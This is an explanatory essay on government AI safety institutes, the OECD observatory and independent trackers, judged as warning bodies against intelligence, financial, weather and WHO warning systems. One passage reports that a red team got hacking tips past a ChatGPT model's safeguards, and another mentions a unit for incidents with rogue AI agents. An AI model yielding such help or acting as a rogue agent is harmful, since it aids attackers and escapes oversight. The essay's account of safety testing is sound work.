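# AI safety institutes, observatories and trackers as warning bodies

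## The bodies that watch frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to study and test these models, while universities, charities and international organisations follow their progress from outside. No government is publicly known to run an office solely to warn of dangerous developments in frontier AI. A warning here means a judgement that harm may be coming, given to someone able to act while action can still help. Storm forecasters and tsunami centres are assigned to give such warnings, but in AI, parts of this work are done by bodies that exist for research, standards, statistics or policy advice.

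The bodies that watch frontier AI fall into four groups. The first is government institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its smaller American counterpart (the US centre), which has had three names in three years. The second is the AI Policy Observatory of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich democracies. The third is independent trackers such as Epoch AI and METR, and the fourth is expert panels that summarise the science for governments.

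### Some basic terms

AI models that lead the frontier in January can trail by summer, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, follow some months behind. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber skills as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This gap gives governments a rough estimate of how long only a few companies will have a dangerous capability before it spreads.

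A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, before or after its release. One of UK AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster, according to a 2026 New York Times profile of the institute in The Indian Express. The institute separately tests safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Its red team, whose members play the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

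Pre-deployment access lets evaluators run such tests before a company releases a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Even with such access, the institute's researchers do not learn how the companies train their top models, according to the same profile.

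A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, often 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself takes. Doubling time is the time a measured quantity takes to double, and small differences in it matter a good deal. A one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in a year if it doubles every four months, but to only a little over three hours if it doubles every seven.

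### From Bletchley Park to autumn 2026

The British institute goes back to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled that the pace of development surprised even them. The government first set up a taskforce on frontier models, and in November 2023 Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own the same month. Japan's institute followed in February 2024 and the EU's AI Office in May.

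IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from a US think tank, describes what the British, American and Japanese institutes had in common. They were technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate on the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Their work centred on evaluations, and their three core functions were research, standards and cooperation. Warning is not one of these functions, but a body that tests models for dangerous capabilities may well be the first in government to find something to warn about. The brief also records a criticism relevant to warning, that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

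At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to link their institutes in an international network. Germany and Italy joined without an institute running or planned. Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, written a few months later, says members could interpret their shared aim of promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI much as they liked. Governments and companies at Seoul also promised to set shared thresholds for "severe risks" by the Paris summit of February 2025. Every institute could have used such thresholds to decide when to raise the alarm, but governments had not adopted any by the end of the Paris summit.

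The institutes then began to change their names. On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The science and technology department (DSIT), the institute's parent at the time, explained in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the new name reflected a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle insisted that the work would not change, but the institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office.

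The US also dropped "safety" in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), removed the word from the name of the associated industry consortium in May 2026, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) reported. The network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name used in DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* when the two countries signed a cooperation agreement that same month.

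In July 2026 the British government broke up DSIT and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, which serves the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The move brought the institute closer to the people who would have to act on a warning. In the autumn President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name can mislead because the centre tests ordinary frontier models, while researchers keep that term for systems that surpass humans at every mental task, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out.

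### The government institutes today

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its mission is to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". In mid-2026 its website listed £66 million in funding per financial year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. The institute also said there that it informs policymakers in Britain and allied countries about emerging capabilities and risks, which is the closest its self-description comes to warning. In October 2026 the government promised it an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This is a total rather than an annual figure, so it can't be added directly to the £66 million. The same Budget set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond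 to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

Access to new models still depends on goodwill. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government (WAM, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).

The US centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The centre had no permanent head at the time. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems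 performed.

The centre still publishes some work. Earlier in the year it assessed Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. In October it and two security agencies issued advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the centre and released the same month. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. All this work shows developers and evaluators how to measure or contain a danger, but it is less useful to a minister who wants to know whether the danger has arrived.

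NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's tasks, which include serving as industry's main point of contact in government, signing voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. The centre is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", which fits poorly with a warning role because the most useful warnings concern risks nobody can yet demonstrate.

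Unlike the other bodies, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces a law, the EU AI Act. It also evaluates general-purpose models for what the Act calls systemic risk. The Centre for Future Generations argued in 2024 that the Office was not really a safety institute, because its remit was too broad and its AI safety unit still had no head more than 100 days after the Office's launch. At a similar age, UK AISI's forerunner had already published a progress report. That criticism concerned the Office's first months, but the underlying worry was about its dual role, since an enforcer may find it harder to win the trust of the companies whose models it wants to study.

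Other governments have bodies of their own, most of them small or young:

- Japan's institute, inside the state Information-technology Promotion Agency, works mainly on how to design and run evaluations.
- Singapore gave the role to its Digital Trust Centre, which dates from 2022 and began with a grant of S$50 million.
- South Korea opened an institute in November 2024 within a state electronics research laboratory.
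- Canada budgeted C$50 million over five years, from 2024, for its institute.
- Australia opened its institute in 2026 and agreed in May to exchange information on frontier capabilities with UK AISI.
- India announced in January 2025 an institute that works through a network of universities and research centres.
- France started an AI evaluation centre in 2024 under two public laboratories, and in 2025 created a national institute to coordinate such work.
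- China has an association of existing universities and laboratories, launched in February 2025, that acts as its counterpart to the foreign institutes.

### Observatory, trackers and expert panels

The OECD opened its AI Policy Observatory in February 2020, well before the Bletchley summit. It collects national AI policies, statistics and press reports of AI incidents, but it does not test models.

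Some trackers are independent of government. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group founded in 2022, publishes data on the computing power, cost and performance of leading models. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, began in 2022 as a team at another non-profit and became independent in 2023. It is the main source of time-horizon measurements. Stanford University's AI Index, first published in 2017, is a broader yearly survey of research, investment, policy and public opinion.

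Expert syntheses take longer to produce and have more named contributors. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and report once a year.

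| Body | Founded | Parent | Staff or budget | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | 100+ technical staff and £66m a year (mid-2026); £120m extra (October 2026) | Model evaluations, safety research |
| US centre | Announced November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | $10m a year (November 2026) | Evaluations, voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Office | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5m to set up (2024) | Enforcement of the AI Act, codes of practice |
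| OECD AI Policy Observatory | February 2020 | OECD | OECD staff | Policy database, incident monitor |
| Epoch AI | 2022 | None (non-profit) | Largely grant-funded | Data on AI trends |
| METR | 2022; independent since 2023 | None (non-profit) | Largely donor-funded | Time horizons, evaluation reports |
| AI Index | 2017 | Stanford University | University staff and a steering committee | Yearly report |
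| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned November 2023 | Participating governments | About 100 experts | Periodic synthesis of the science |
| UN scientific panel on AI | August 2025 | UN General Assembly | 40 members | Yearly assessment |

Some of these bodies already have direct access to the head of government. On 29 November 2026, UK AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote publicly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. But bodies with this access may not use it, and most of the others publish for anyone who cares to read. If these bodies saw a dangerous development coming, which of them would tell a government in time, and would any be obliged to?

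## What counts as a warning

American intelligence agencies began to treat warning as a specialty after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, and their former analysts have written much of the careful work on it. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) describes a warning as a belief reached by reasoning that nobody can confirm until it is too late. Collecting facts is not enough to produce one. Grabo, who first wrote the textbook as a classified document in the 1970s, also insists that a warning "does not exist until it has been conveyed to the policymaker", who must know that he has been warned.

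Davis (2003), a CIA veteran writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, defines warning analysis as analysis meant to prevent or limit damage by giving officials timely and convincing assessments that help them act. He ranks limiting damage above predicting correctly. *Strategic Warning Intelligence*, by Gentry and Gordon, covers long-range warning, which alerts senior leaders to developing threats and opportunities, usually six months to two years ahead. Tactical warning comes when an attack is imminent or under way, and leaves little time for anything but defence.

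These writers disagree about how much a warning has to achieve. Grabo thinks the whole effort is in vain if no action follows. In *The Warning Renaissance*, a study for the US National Intelligence University, Proctor (2024) found that older writings mostly share her view, while the serving practitioners he consulted thought a warning need only prompt a decision, even if that is to do nothing. The practitioners' standard is fairer to a warning body, because a minister may understand a warning and still have good reasons to wait.

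A judgement of possible harm counts as a warning if it reaches someone able to act, in time and in words they can recognise as a warning. It still counts if it turns out to be wrong or the recipient rejects it.

### Warning and its neighbours

Warning depends on monitoring, which means watching something and recording changes, but a steady stream of updates can mislead. Grabo observed that fewer new signs often appear in the last days before an attack than in the preceding weeks. Analysts who report only what is new may then suggest that the danger is receding. She thought the best warnings came from people who had time to reread months of old material, and analysts who report daily rarely have that time.

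A capability evaluation, such as UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, measures what a model can do. Before the result can serve as a warning, someone has to judge who could obtain the model, what they might do with it and how soon. Military analysts traditionally treat a threat as capability plus intent, though Proctor thinks this is too narrow for complex systems, where harm can arise without anyone intending it. Grabo noticed that telling a minister only that an adversary can attack if he chooses may be reassuring, because it suggests that the adversary has not yet chosen to.

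A forecast gives the likelihood of a future event, and it can be accurate without warning anybody. Forecasters can pick questions that are interesting or easy to score, but Davis wanted warning analysts to pick the dangers that could do the most damage, even if others were more likely.

Incident reports describe harm that has already happened, so they come too late to warn of that incident, but they can support a warning about the next one. Grabo's textbook distinguishes an indicator, which is a step that analysts expect an enemy to take before attacking, from an indication, which is evidence that the step is under way. A small AI incident may likewise be an indication of a bigger one, but it is much easier to recognise as one if someone has already written down what to look for.

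Advocacy is the hardest activity to distinguish from warning, because a warning also has to persuade. Gentry and Gordon's fuller definition of warning, which Gilmour quotes, includes a recommendation that leaders consider a decision or action. Davis instead says that analysts identify and evaluate possible measures, while officials recommend and choose among them. On either view, an institute could tell a minister that a model may soon help amateurs build a weapon and that delaying its release would reduce the danger. Campaigning for a law against such models would go beyond warning. Outside groups can also warn, and Proctor cites a theory of conflict warning that explicitly covers non-governmental organisations.

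### Hard cases

A tide gauge that records a tsunami but isn't connected to any alarm provides only a measurement, because no one has judged what the reading means or alerted the people on the beach. If engineers connect the gauge to a siren that sounds above a chosen water level, the two together can provide a warning, because people judged what the reading would mean when they chose the level.

A correct finding on page 140 of a public report is harder to classify, because it contains a judgement and in principle anyone can read it. Grabo's rule excludes it because the official who could act does not know that anyone has warned him. She had seen agencies search their old publications for ominous phrases after a crisis, then present the phrases as proof of foresight. She pointed out that busy officials may have had time to read only the first paragraph. The finding becomes a warning if somebody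 takes it to the official and explains what it means.

A private call to a minister counts as a warning even if it leaves no record, because the minister then knows and can act. In October 1962, American intelligence agencies could not mention the Soviet missiles in Cuba in any of their usual publications during the week between the discovery and President Kennedy's speech. Anyone judging the agencies by those publications would have concluded that they had missed the missiles. Similarly, an AI institute that has published no warning may still have given one privately. But when a call is unrecorded, nobody can later establish what the caller said or hold the minister to a reply.

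The last case is a forecast that prompts action and so fails to come true. If the purpose of a warning is to limit damage, this is the most successful kind, although it will count as a mistake in any score of predictions. In *Warning Intelligence* (1987), Grabo remarks that such successes may go unnoticed even inside government, because "a non-event attracts no attention". Some warnings also look like false alarms even though they were sound when issued. In the first months of the Second World War, for example, Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe, which made sound warnings appear wrong. To judge a warning fairly, assessors have to consider what the evidence supported at the time and what would probably have happened if nobody had acted. This is easier if those who issued the warning stated what they expected to happen without a response.

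### Where warnings fail

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that warning outcomes fall on a spectrum from full success to complete failure. A warning can fail at five points, and may pass several of them before failing at the next. According to Proctor, the CIA has described warning as a "fragile chain". *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* makes a similar point about the many people in the American system who handle information before it reaches someone with authority to decide.

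The first way warning can fail is that nobody sees the danger. Grabo thought the United States could have avoided the disaster at Pearl Harbor if it had fully used its available reconnaissance to search for the Japanese fleet. But commanders who did not expect an attack had little reason to order such a search.

People sometimes see warning signs without understanding them. In 1962, one group of American analysts studied the Soviet Union and Berlin while another studied Latin America. Each group had part of the explanation for odd Soviet behaviour that year, but they worked largely apart until shortly before the missiles were found in Cuba. In September, the agencies had jointly judged that Moscow would not put nuclear weapons there.

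A danger that analysts understand may still go unreported. Grabo describes cases in which analysts discussed a danger with one another but never put it in print, or in which editors and other agencies added so many qualifications that the meaning was lost. Before the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, important items apparently never reached senior intelligence officials, partly because there was too much material to pass on.

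Even a clear message may not be believed. After Hitler had postponed his attack more than once, neither the French nor the Dutch put their forces on alert for the one that came on 10 May 1940. The same can happen when the news is unwelcome. *Does Strategic Warning Intelligence Matter?*, Manosevitz's review of Gentry and Gordon's book, recounts their example from October 1990, when American intelligence correctly warned that Yugoslavia was close to collapse and senior officials ignored the warning.

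Finally, people may believe a warning but do too little about it. Davis reads the public record as showing that intelligence agencies warned of a major attack before 11 September 2001, and that officials believed the warning but did not take protective measures to match. He suggests that they were unwilling to accept the political and economic consequences of such measures.

When a warning doesn't lead to action, it is not always possible to tell which step failed. In November 1950, with Chinese troops already in Korea, an interagency committee gave what Grabo calls a substantial warning of major intervention about ten days before the Chinese offensive. No one ordered the American-led advance to stop. Grabo concedes that nobody can now establish who read the committee's judgement or how many of those readers believed it.

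### How likely must the harm be?

Analysts hold back some warnings because they are waiting to be sure. How sure they should be depends on how burdensome a precaution is and how much harm it would prevent.

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L, and the harm has a probability of p. Taking the precaution costs C whether or not the harm arrives. Doing nothing costs L if it arrives and zero if it does not, which averages out at p × L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or, dividing both sides by L, when

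p > C/L

With C = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 5%. If the harm has a 10% chance of happening on each of 100 separate occasions, taking the precaution every time costs 100, and about ninety of those precautions will look wasted. Never taking it costs about 200, because the harm happens about ten times at 20 each.

A body that waits for 90% confidence would give no warning on any of the hundred occasions. That would make sense only if C/L were 0.9, meaning that the precaution cost 18 to avert a loss of 20. Few people who ask for near-certainty would say the two are that close. Grabo, who reached much the same conclusion, thought that if analysts in early December 1941 had put the chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor at even 10%, the navy would probably have dispersed its ships.

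The simple rule assumes that the precaution averts the whole loss. If it averts only half, the saving falls to 10 and the threshold doubles to 10%. If it averts a twentieth or less, no probability is high enough to justify it. Late precautions usually avert less. If a body waits until its evidence supports a probability of 60%, the precaution might by then avert just 8% of the loss. The threshold would then be 62.5%, so the precaution would not be justified despite the better evidence.

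The rule also assumes that costs and losses are comparable and fall on the same people. Delaying a new AI model costs its developer money, while much of the harm from releasing it could fall on strangers. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the loss will compare a cost of 1 with a loss of 2, and will act only if the probability of the loss is above 50%. A government that counts everyone's losses will still act above 5%. Comparing money with lives is harder still, and no formula determines how much money a life is worth.

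Precautions can themselves do harm. Grabo notes that mobilising an army may provoke the attack it is meant to deter. C should include any such harm. False alarms may also make people slower to believe the next warning. If each false alarm does damage worth F, the threshold becomes (C + F)/(L + F). With F = 1, it rises from 5% to about 9.5%, which is still far below 90%.

The rule is least helpful for the very largest dangers. If L is the death of a large part of humanity, C/L is close to zero, and even a tiny p seems to justify almost any precaution. The decision then depends entirely on the estimate of p, which for an unprecedented event may be little better than a guess. Grabo wanted warning analysts to report improbable dangers that could be critically important, but not to simply assume the worst case, since they would soon lose all credibility.

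The analyst often knows little about C. A minister can better judge what a precaution would cost in money and political support, and may have several to choose from. If the loss is 20 and each precaution would work, extra testing at a cost of 0.2 is worthwhile when the probability of the loss is above 1%, while halting a project at a cost of 5 requires a probability above 25%. An analyst's honest estimate of 10% is therefore useful to the minister, even though it supports the tests and not the halt.

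### Seven tests of a warning function

A body can guard against these failures only if its design gives it the means. Seven tests follow from the definition and the weak points in the chain. An office built to warn should pass all seven. A de facto warning unit, which does some of this work without being assigned it, fails the first test but may do well on others. Proctor also ends with seven principles, but his are mostly about how analysts should think and persuade.

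1. The body has an assigned task. A law, minister or founding document makes warning part of its job, so that speaking up is not a favour or an act of courage. CIA doctrine has long held that every analyst is a warning analyst. Gentry and Gordon reject this and prefer a small, dedicated unit of senior analysts. Proctor sees a risk in both arrangements, since staff outside a special unit may leave warning to it, and staff without one may leave it to each other.

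2. It has access to the evidence. For frontier AI this includes models before release and incidents inside the companies. It may also include knowledge of what the government itself is doing, because Grabo found that analysts could misread an adversary's move if they did not know which of their own side's actions had provoked it.

3. It states a judgement. Words such as "possibly" and "likely" mean different things even to people who have discussed the same evidence for years, so a number or a defined scale is safer. The judgement should also report serious dissent, since Grabo found that in past crises a minority had often been right. A regular statement that there is no current threat counts as well, because it shows that someone has looked.

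4. It has a named addressee. "Policymakers" or "the international community" will not do. The addressee must be a person or office with the authority to take the precaution, or the public itself where ordinary people can protect themselves.

5. It has a trigger for speaking. The body decides in advance what finding or probability obliges it to warn, ideally with the cost-loss threshold in mind. The US Defense Department's watch conditions, for example, rise in four steps from an environment for crisis to an imminent one. A date in the calendar is a poor substitute. Davis recalls a senior official's indignation at analysts who seemed to issue warnings to meet weekly quotas.

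6. Its cadence leaves lead time. The time needed to collect evidence, agree on a judgement and deliver it, plus the time the addressee needs to act, has to be shorter than the time the danger takes to arrive. Suppose a dangerous capability will spread to open-weight models in five months. A body that takes three months to report leaves the government two, and a yearly report could easily miss the whole period.

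7. Someone is bound to respond. The addressee need not obey, but must decide within a set time and give reasons, including reasons for doing nothing. Such a duty cannot make a minister believe a warning. It does make it harder to ignore one quietly, and it leaves a record from which others can work out whether the analysts or the government failed.

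## How offices built to warn are set up

Governments have built systems to warn of military attack, financial crisis, dangerous weather and epidemics. None of the four passes all seven tests, and all four struggle with the last, a duty to respond. Their founding documents contain three kinds of provision. A mandate makes warning part of a body's task, a power allows it to issue a formal warning, and a duty requires it to warn when stated conditions are met.

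### American intelligence warning

In June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South, American intelligence agencies were still negotiating the charter of a committee meant to give timely warning of Soviet military action. They eventually set up the Watch Committee, which brought together senior officers from the main agencies. Patton describes its weekly routine in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*. A permanent staff of 25 screened incoming reports and drew up an agenda on Monday. Each agency held its own meeting on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning the committee met for two or three hours and wrote its conclusions during the meeting, and officials received the printed report on Friday. In a crisis, the committee sometimes got a conclusion to the White House less than an hour after being called to meet.

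The committee looked for patterns of activity that would make sense as preparation for war, and had no fixed trigger for a warning. Its staff listed what to look for. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice closed subway stations or fire engines missing from their usual places, which could confirm a suspected civil defence alert. The committee issued warnings in grades. It might at first express only unease, later name the further steps that could mean war was imminent, and finally state its conviction that an attack was coming. The staff had no satisfactory list for missiles, which were then new. Patton expected one only after his own side had more experience with its missiles and more information about Soviet ones.

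Critics complained that joint drafting reduced the committee's conclusions to whatever every agency could accept. On 3 March 1975 a Strategic Warning Staff of ten analysts took over, according to *Changes in the Strategic Warning Mechanism* (1975). The agencies had to give this staff all relevant information, and it could present its own interpretation even if they disagreed. Its warning notices went to the Director of Central Intelligence, who headed the CIA and coordinated the other agencies, and he would notify the President. If there was not enough time for that, the official in charge of strategic warning could go to the President directly.

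By 1981 the agencies also had a National Intelligence Officer for Warning, a senior official who advised the Director on warning across all of them. Charles Allen held the post in the summer of 1990, when Iraq massed troops on the border of Kuwait. On 25 July he issued a "warning of war" that put the chance of an attack at 60%, and on 1 August he warned that an attack was imminent. Iraq invaded the next day. The eight days between the first warning and the invasion would have been enough for a public threat or a show of force, but Arab leaders had assured the US government that Saddam Hussein was bluffing, and senior officials did little.

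Two years later the Director asked a group of outside experts and officials whether the system still made sense. Their report, the DCI Task Force's *Improving Intelligence Warning* (1992), drew on 47 witnesses. Users praised the warning officer's work as insightful and often ahead of events, but the Task Force called the post a "token approach" because the officer had too little staff and authority. Nobody below the Director was accountable for warning. The Task Force also concluded that every major warning failure in five decades came from poor analysis and none from a simple lack of information. This is hard to reconcile with Grabo's view that more reconnaissance could have averted the Pearl Harbor disaster.

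The reply, the Director of Central Intelligence's *Warning* (1992), is a short memorandum dated 17 July that comes close to a complete design for a warning office. It limits warning to developments no more than six months ahead that could draw in American forces or suddenly damage American interests, such as coups, wars between other countries and surges of refugees. The warning officer, or any agency's warning unit working through him, could start a report. The agency heads were to receive it within an hour or two of its completion, and their agencies had to respond in writing by a deadline the warning officer set. The Director then decided whether to send the warning on to policymakers and whether to commission a fuller estimate. If he sent it on, the agencies also had to collect more information on the subject. A separate official was to review the whole system every six months.

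This design made it hard for the agencies to ignore a warning quietly. But the duty to reply applied only within the intelligence community, so the policymakers who had not acted on Allen's warnings in 1990 still did not have to respond. The Director could also keep a warning from reaching them at all.

The post of warning officer did not last. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)* lists the 14 subjects that had a National Intelligence Officer around 2011, and warning is not among them. The Defense Department kept its own warning policy. The directive from DoD (2013) calls for alerting the department's leadership as early as possible, a narrower audience than the President and his advisers.

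### Specialists or every analyst

After the post ended, ordinary analysts became largely responsible for American warning, an arrangement that Gentry and Gordon reject. Patton had argued against it decades earlier. He thought training every intelligence officer to watch for war would meet the same obstacles as "a highway safety campaign or a campaign against sin", and that if it succeeded too well, it might fill reports with alarm. He preferred a small group who read everything with an attack in mind and relied on regional experts for depth. The group might raise too many false alarms, but he believed joint review by several agencies would restrain it.

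The DCI Task Force found that the two kinds of analyst used the same logic and kinds of source. Warning analysts were more likely to spot a threat because they set out to find one.

Proctor thinks supporters of warning specialists have not shown that warning takes talents other good analysts lack. In his view, any analyst can learn to ask what might happen as well as what is most likely. He is much less hopeful about the offices where analysts work, because customers want reports on today's events, managers may judge staff by how much they publish, and analysts who have settled on an explanation find it harder to argue against it. He therefore wants at least some people whose job is to promote warning.

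Proctor also discusses a proposal by Clarke and Eddy for a small national warning office in the White House, with a deliberately vague mandate to look for emerging threats across all departments. The office would be close to decision-makers, but Proctor expects it to face most of the difficulties that earlier warning offices did. This evidence favours specialists, because the pressures Proctor describes act on every ordinary office. But a specialist post is easy to abolish, particularly if its best work prevents the events it warns about.

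### The European Systemic Risk Board

The European Union created the European Systemic Risk Board through Regulation 1092/2010, after the 2008 financial crisis. Supervisors had watched individual banks and paid too little attention to dangers building up across the whole system. The Board sits in Frankfurt and meets at least four times a year. The President of the European Central Bank chairs it, and most of its voting members are the governors of national central banks.

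Article 16 requires the Board to provide warnings when it identifies significant systemic risks, but this requirement is loose because the Board itself decides what counts as significant. It can address a warning to the EU as a whole, to member states, or to European or national authorities. The Board can adopt a warning by simple majority, but needs two-thirds of the votes to publish it.

The Board can also issue recommendations, which propose a remedy and set a timetable. "Act or explain" applies only to recommendations, so the addressee of a warning need not reply. Under Article 17, the addressee of a recommendation must report what it has done and give adequate reasons for anything it has not done. If the Board finds the reasons inadequate, it informs the Council, where the member states' ministers sit.

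The Board has used warnings and recommendations in sequence. In November 2016 it warned eight countries about their housing markets, where prices and household debt were rising. In September 2019 it sent recommendations to six of the eight because the vulnerabilities remained, and it sent first warnings to five other countries, including Germany. Germany received a recommendation in early 2022, and its house prices fell by more than 8% in 2023. The warning came more than three years before the fall and gave the authorities ample time to require more capital from banks. But the Board took more than two years after the warning to issue the recommendation, which obliged Germany to respond.

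The Board issued its first general warning, addressed to the whole financial system, on 22 September 2022, nearly twelve years after it began work. It judged that severe scenarios had become more likely since the start of the year, and pointed to weaker growth, tighter credit and the danger of a sharp fall in asset prices. The next day, a British budget set off a collapse in the price of UK government bonds. The Board published its warning on 29 September, a day after the Bank of England began buying bonds to stop the collapse. Britain had left the EU, but many of the funds at the centre of the collapse were registered in Ireland and Luxembourg.

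It is hard to say whether this was a success. The Board had described the right kind of danger, but the public heard of it too late for the first shock. The EU had no systemic banking crisis in the following year, either because banks and authorities had prepared or because the danger was smaller than the Board feared. When nobody has to respond to a warning, there is little evidence to show which explanation is right.

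### Tornado and tsunami warnings

An act of 1890 gives the US National Weather Service its basic mandate and lists issuing storm warnings among its duties. Its forecasters work around the clock and warn the public, local emergency managers and broadcasters directly.

Each of the service's alert levels corresponds to a different public response. A tornado watch means that conditions favour tornadoes over a wide area during the next several hours, so people should stay alert. A tornado warning means that a spotter has seen a tornado or that radar shows one may be forming, and people in a much smaller area should take shelter at once. For tsunamis, the service also issues an advisory for waves of roughly 0.3 to 1 metre, which endanger swimmers and boats. For waves above about a metre, it issues a warning, and people should move to high ground.

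Many of the criteria are numbers set in advance. A thunderstorm warning requires hail at least an inch across or winds of at least 58 miles an hour. When an earthquake strikes near the coast, the tsunami centres issue a first message within about five minutes, based on the earthquake's size and position, before anyone has measured a wave. On 5 December 2024, after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California, one centre issued a tsunami warning for about five million people. It cancelled the warning little more than an hour later because no dangerous wave had come. By the cost-loss rule, issuing the warning may still have been a good decision, since waiting for a tide gauge reading could have used up all the lead time.

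The service keeps score of its warnings. If *a* is the number of events for which it issued a warning, *b* the number it missed and *c* the number of false alarms, then

probability of detection = a / (a + b)

false alarm ratio = c / (a + c)

Suppose an office issues 100 tornado warnings, a tornado follows 24 of them, and another 6 tornadoes arrive without warning. Its probability of detection is 24/30, or 80%, and its false alarm ratio is 76/100, or 76%. It could raise detection to 100% by issuing a warning for every storm, but its false alarm ratio would rise too. Publishing both scores makes it harder for an office to look good by warning too often or too rarely.

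About 76% of US tornado warnings were false alarms in the years before 22 May 2011, when a tornado killed around 160 people in Joplin, Missouri. Forecasters had followed their procedures, issuing a watch about four hours ahead and a warning 17 minutes before the tornado touched down. The National Weather Service's own review found that most residents did not take shelter at the first warning. They had heard sirens many times before and looked for some further sign that this one was serious. In 2012 several offices in Kansas and Missouri began adding stronger wording to warnings for the most destructive storms, which gave them a higher level of warning to use when an ordinary one might not persuade people to act.

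### The World Health Organization

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country in the world. Governments last rewrote them in full in 2005, with effect from 2007, and have amended them since. They place the first duty on whoever is closest to the evidence. Officials of a government that learns of a worrying outbreak must ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
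- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always require notification. WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them. The government must then give a first reply within 24 hours.

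WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" after hearing an emergency committee of outside experts. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations to governments, which expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. Governments do not have to follow these recommendations, or explain themselves if they take weaker precautions. But a government that goes beyond WHO's advice and significantly restricts international traffic has to report the measure within 48 hours and justify it on health grounds. This rule exists to protect travel and trade.

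The system had its hardest test in January 2020. WHO's office in China picked up a public notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked the government for details the next day. The government replied on 3 January. The emergency committee first met on 22 and 23 January, split over whether the outbreak qualified as an emergency, and asked for more information. The Director-General did not declare an emergency until 30 January. In the week after that meeting, confirmed cases rose from under 600 to about 7,800, though some of the increase came from wider testing.

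An independent panel requested by WHO's member states concluded in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a declaration by the committee's first meeting. The panel was at least as critical of governments, many of which waited through February to see how the disease would develop, although WHO had by then used its strongest alarm. An earlier declaration would have added a week of lead time, less than the several weeks governments wasted by waiting.

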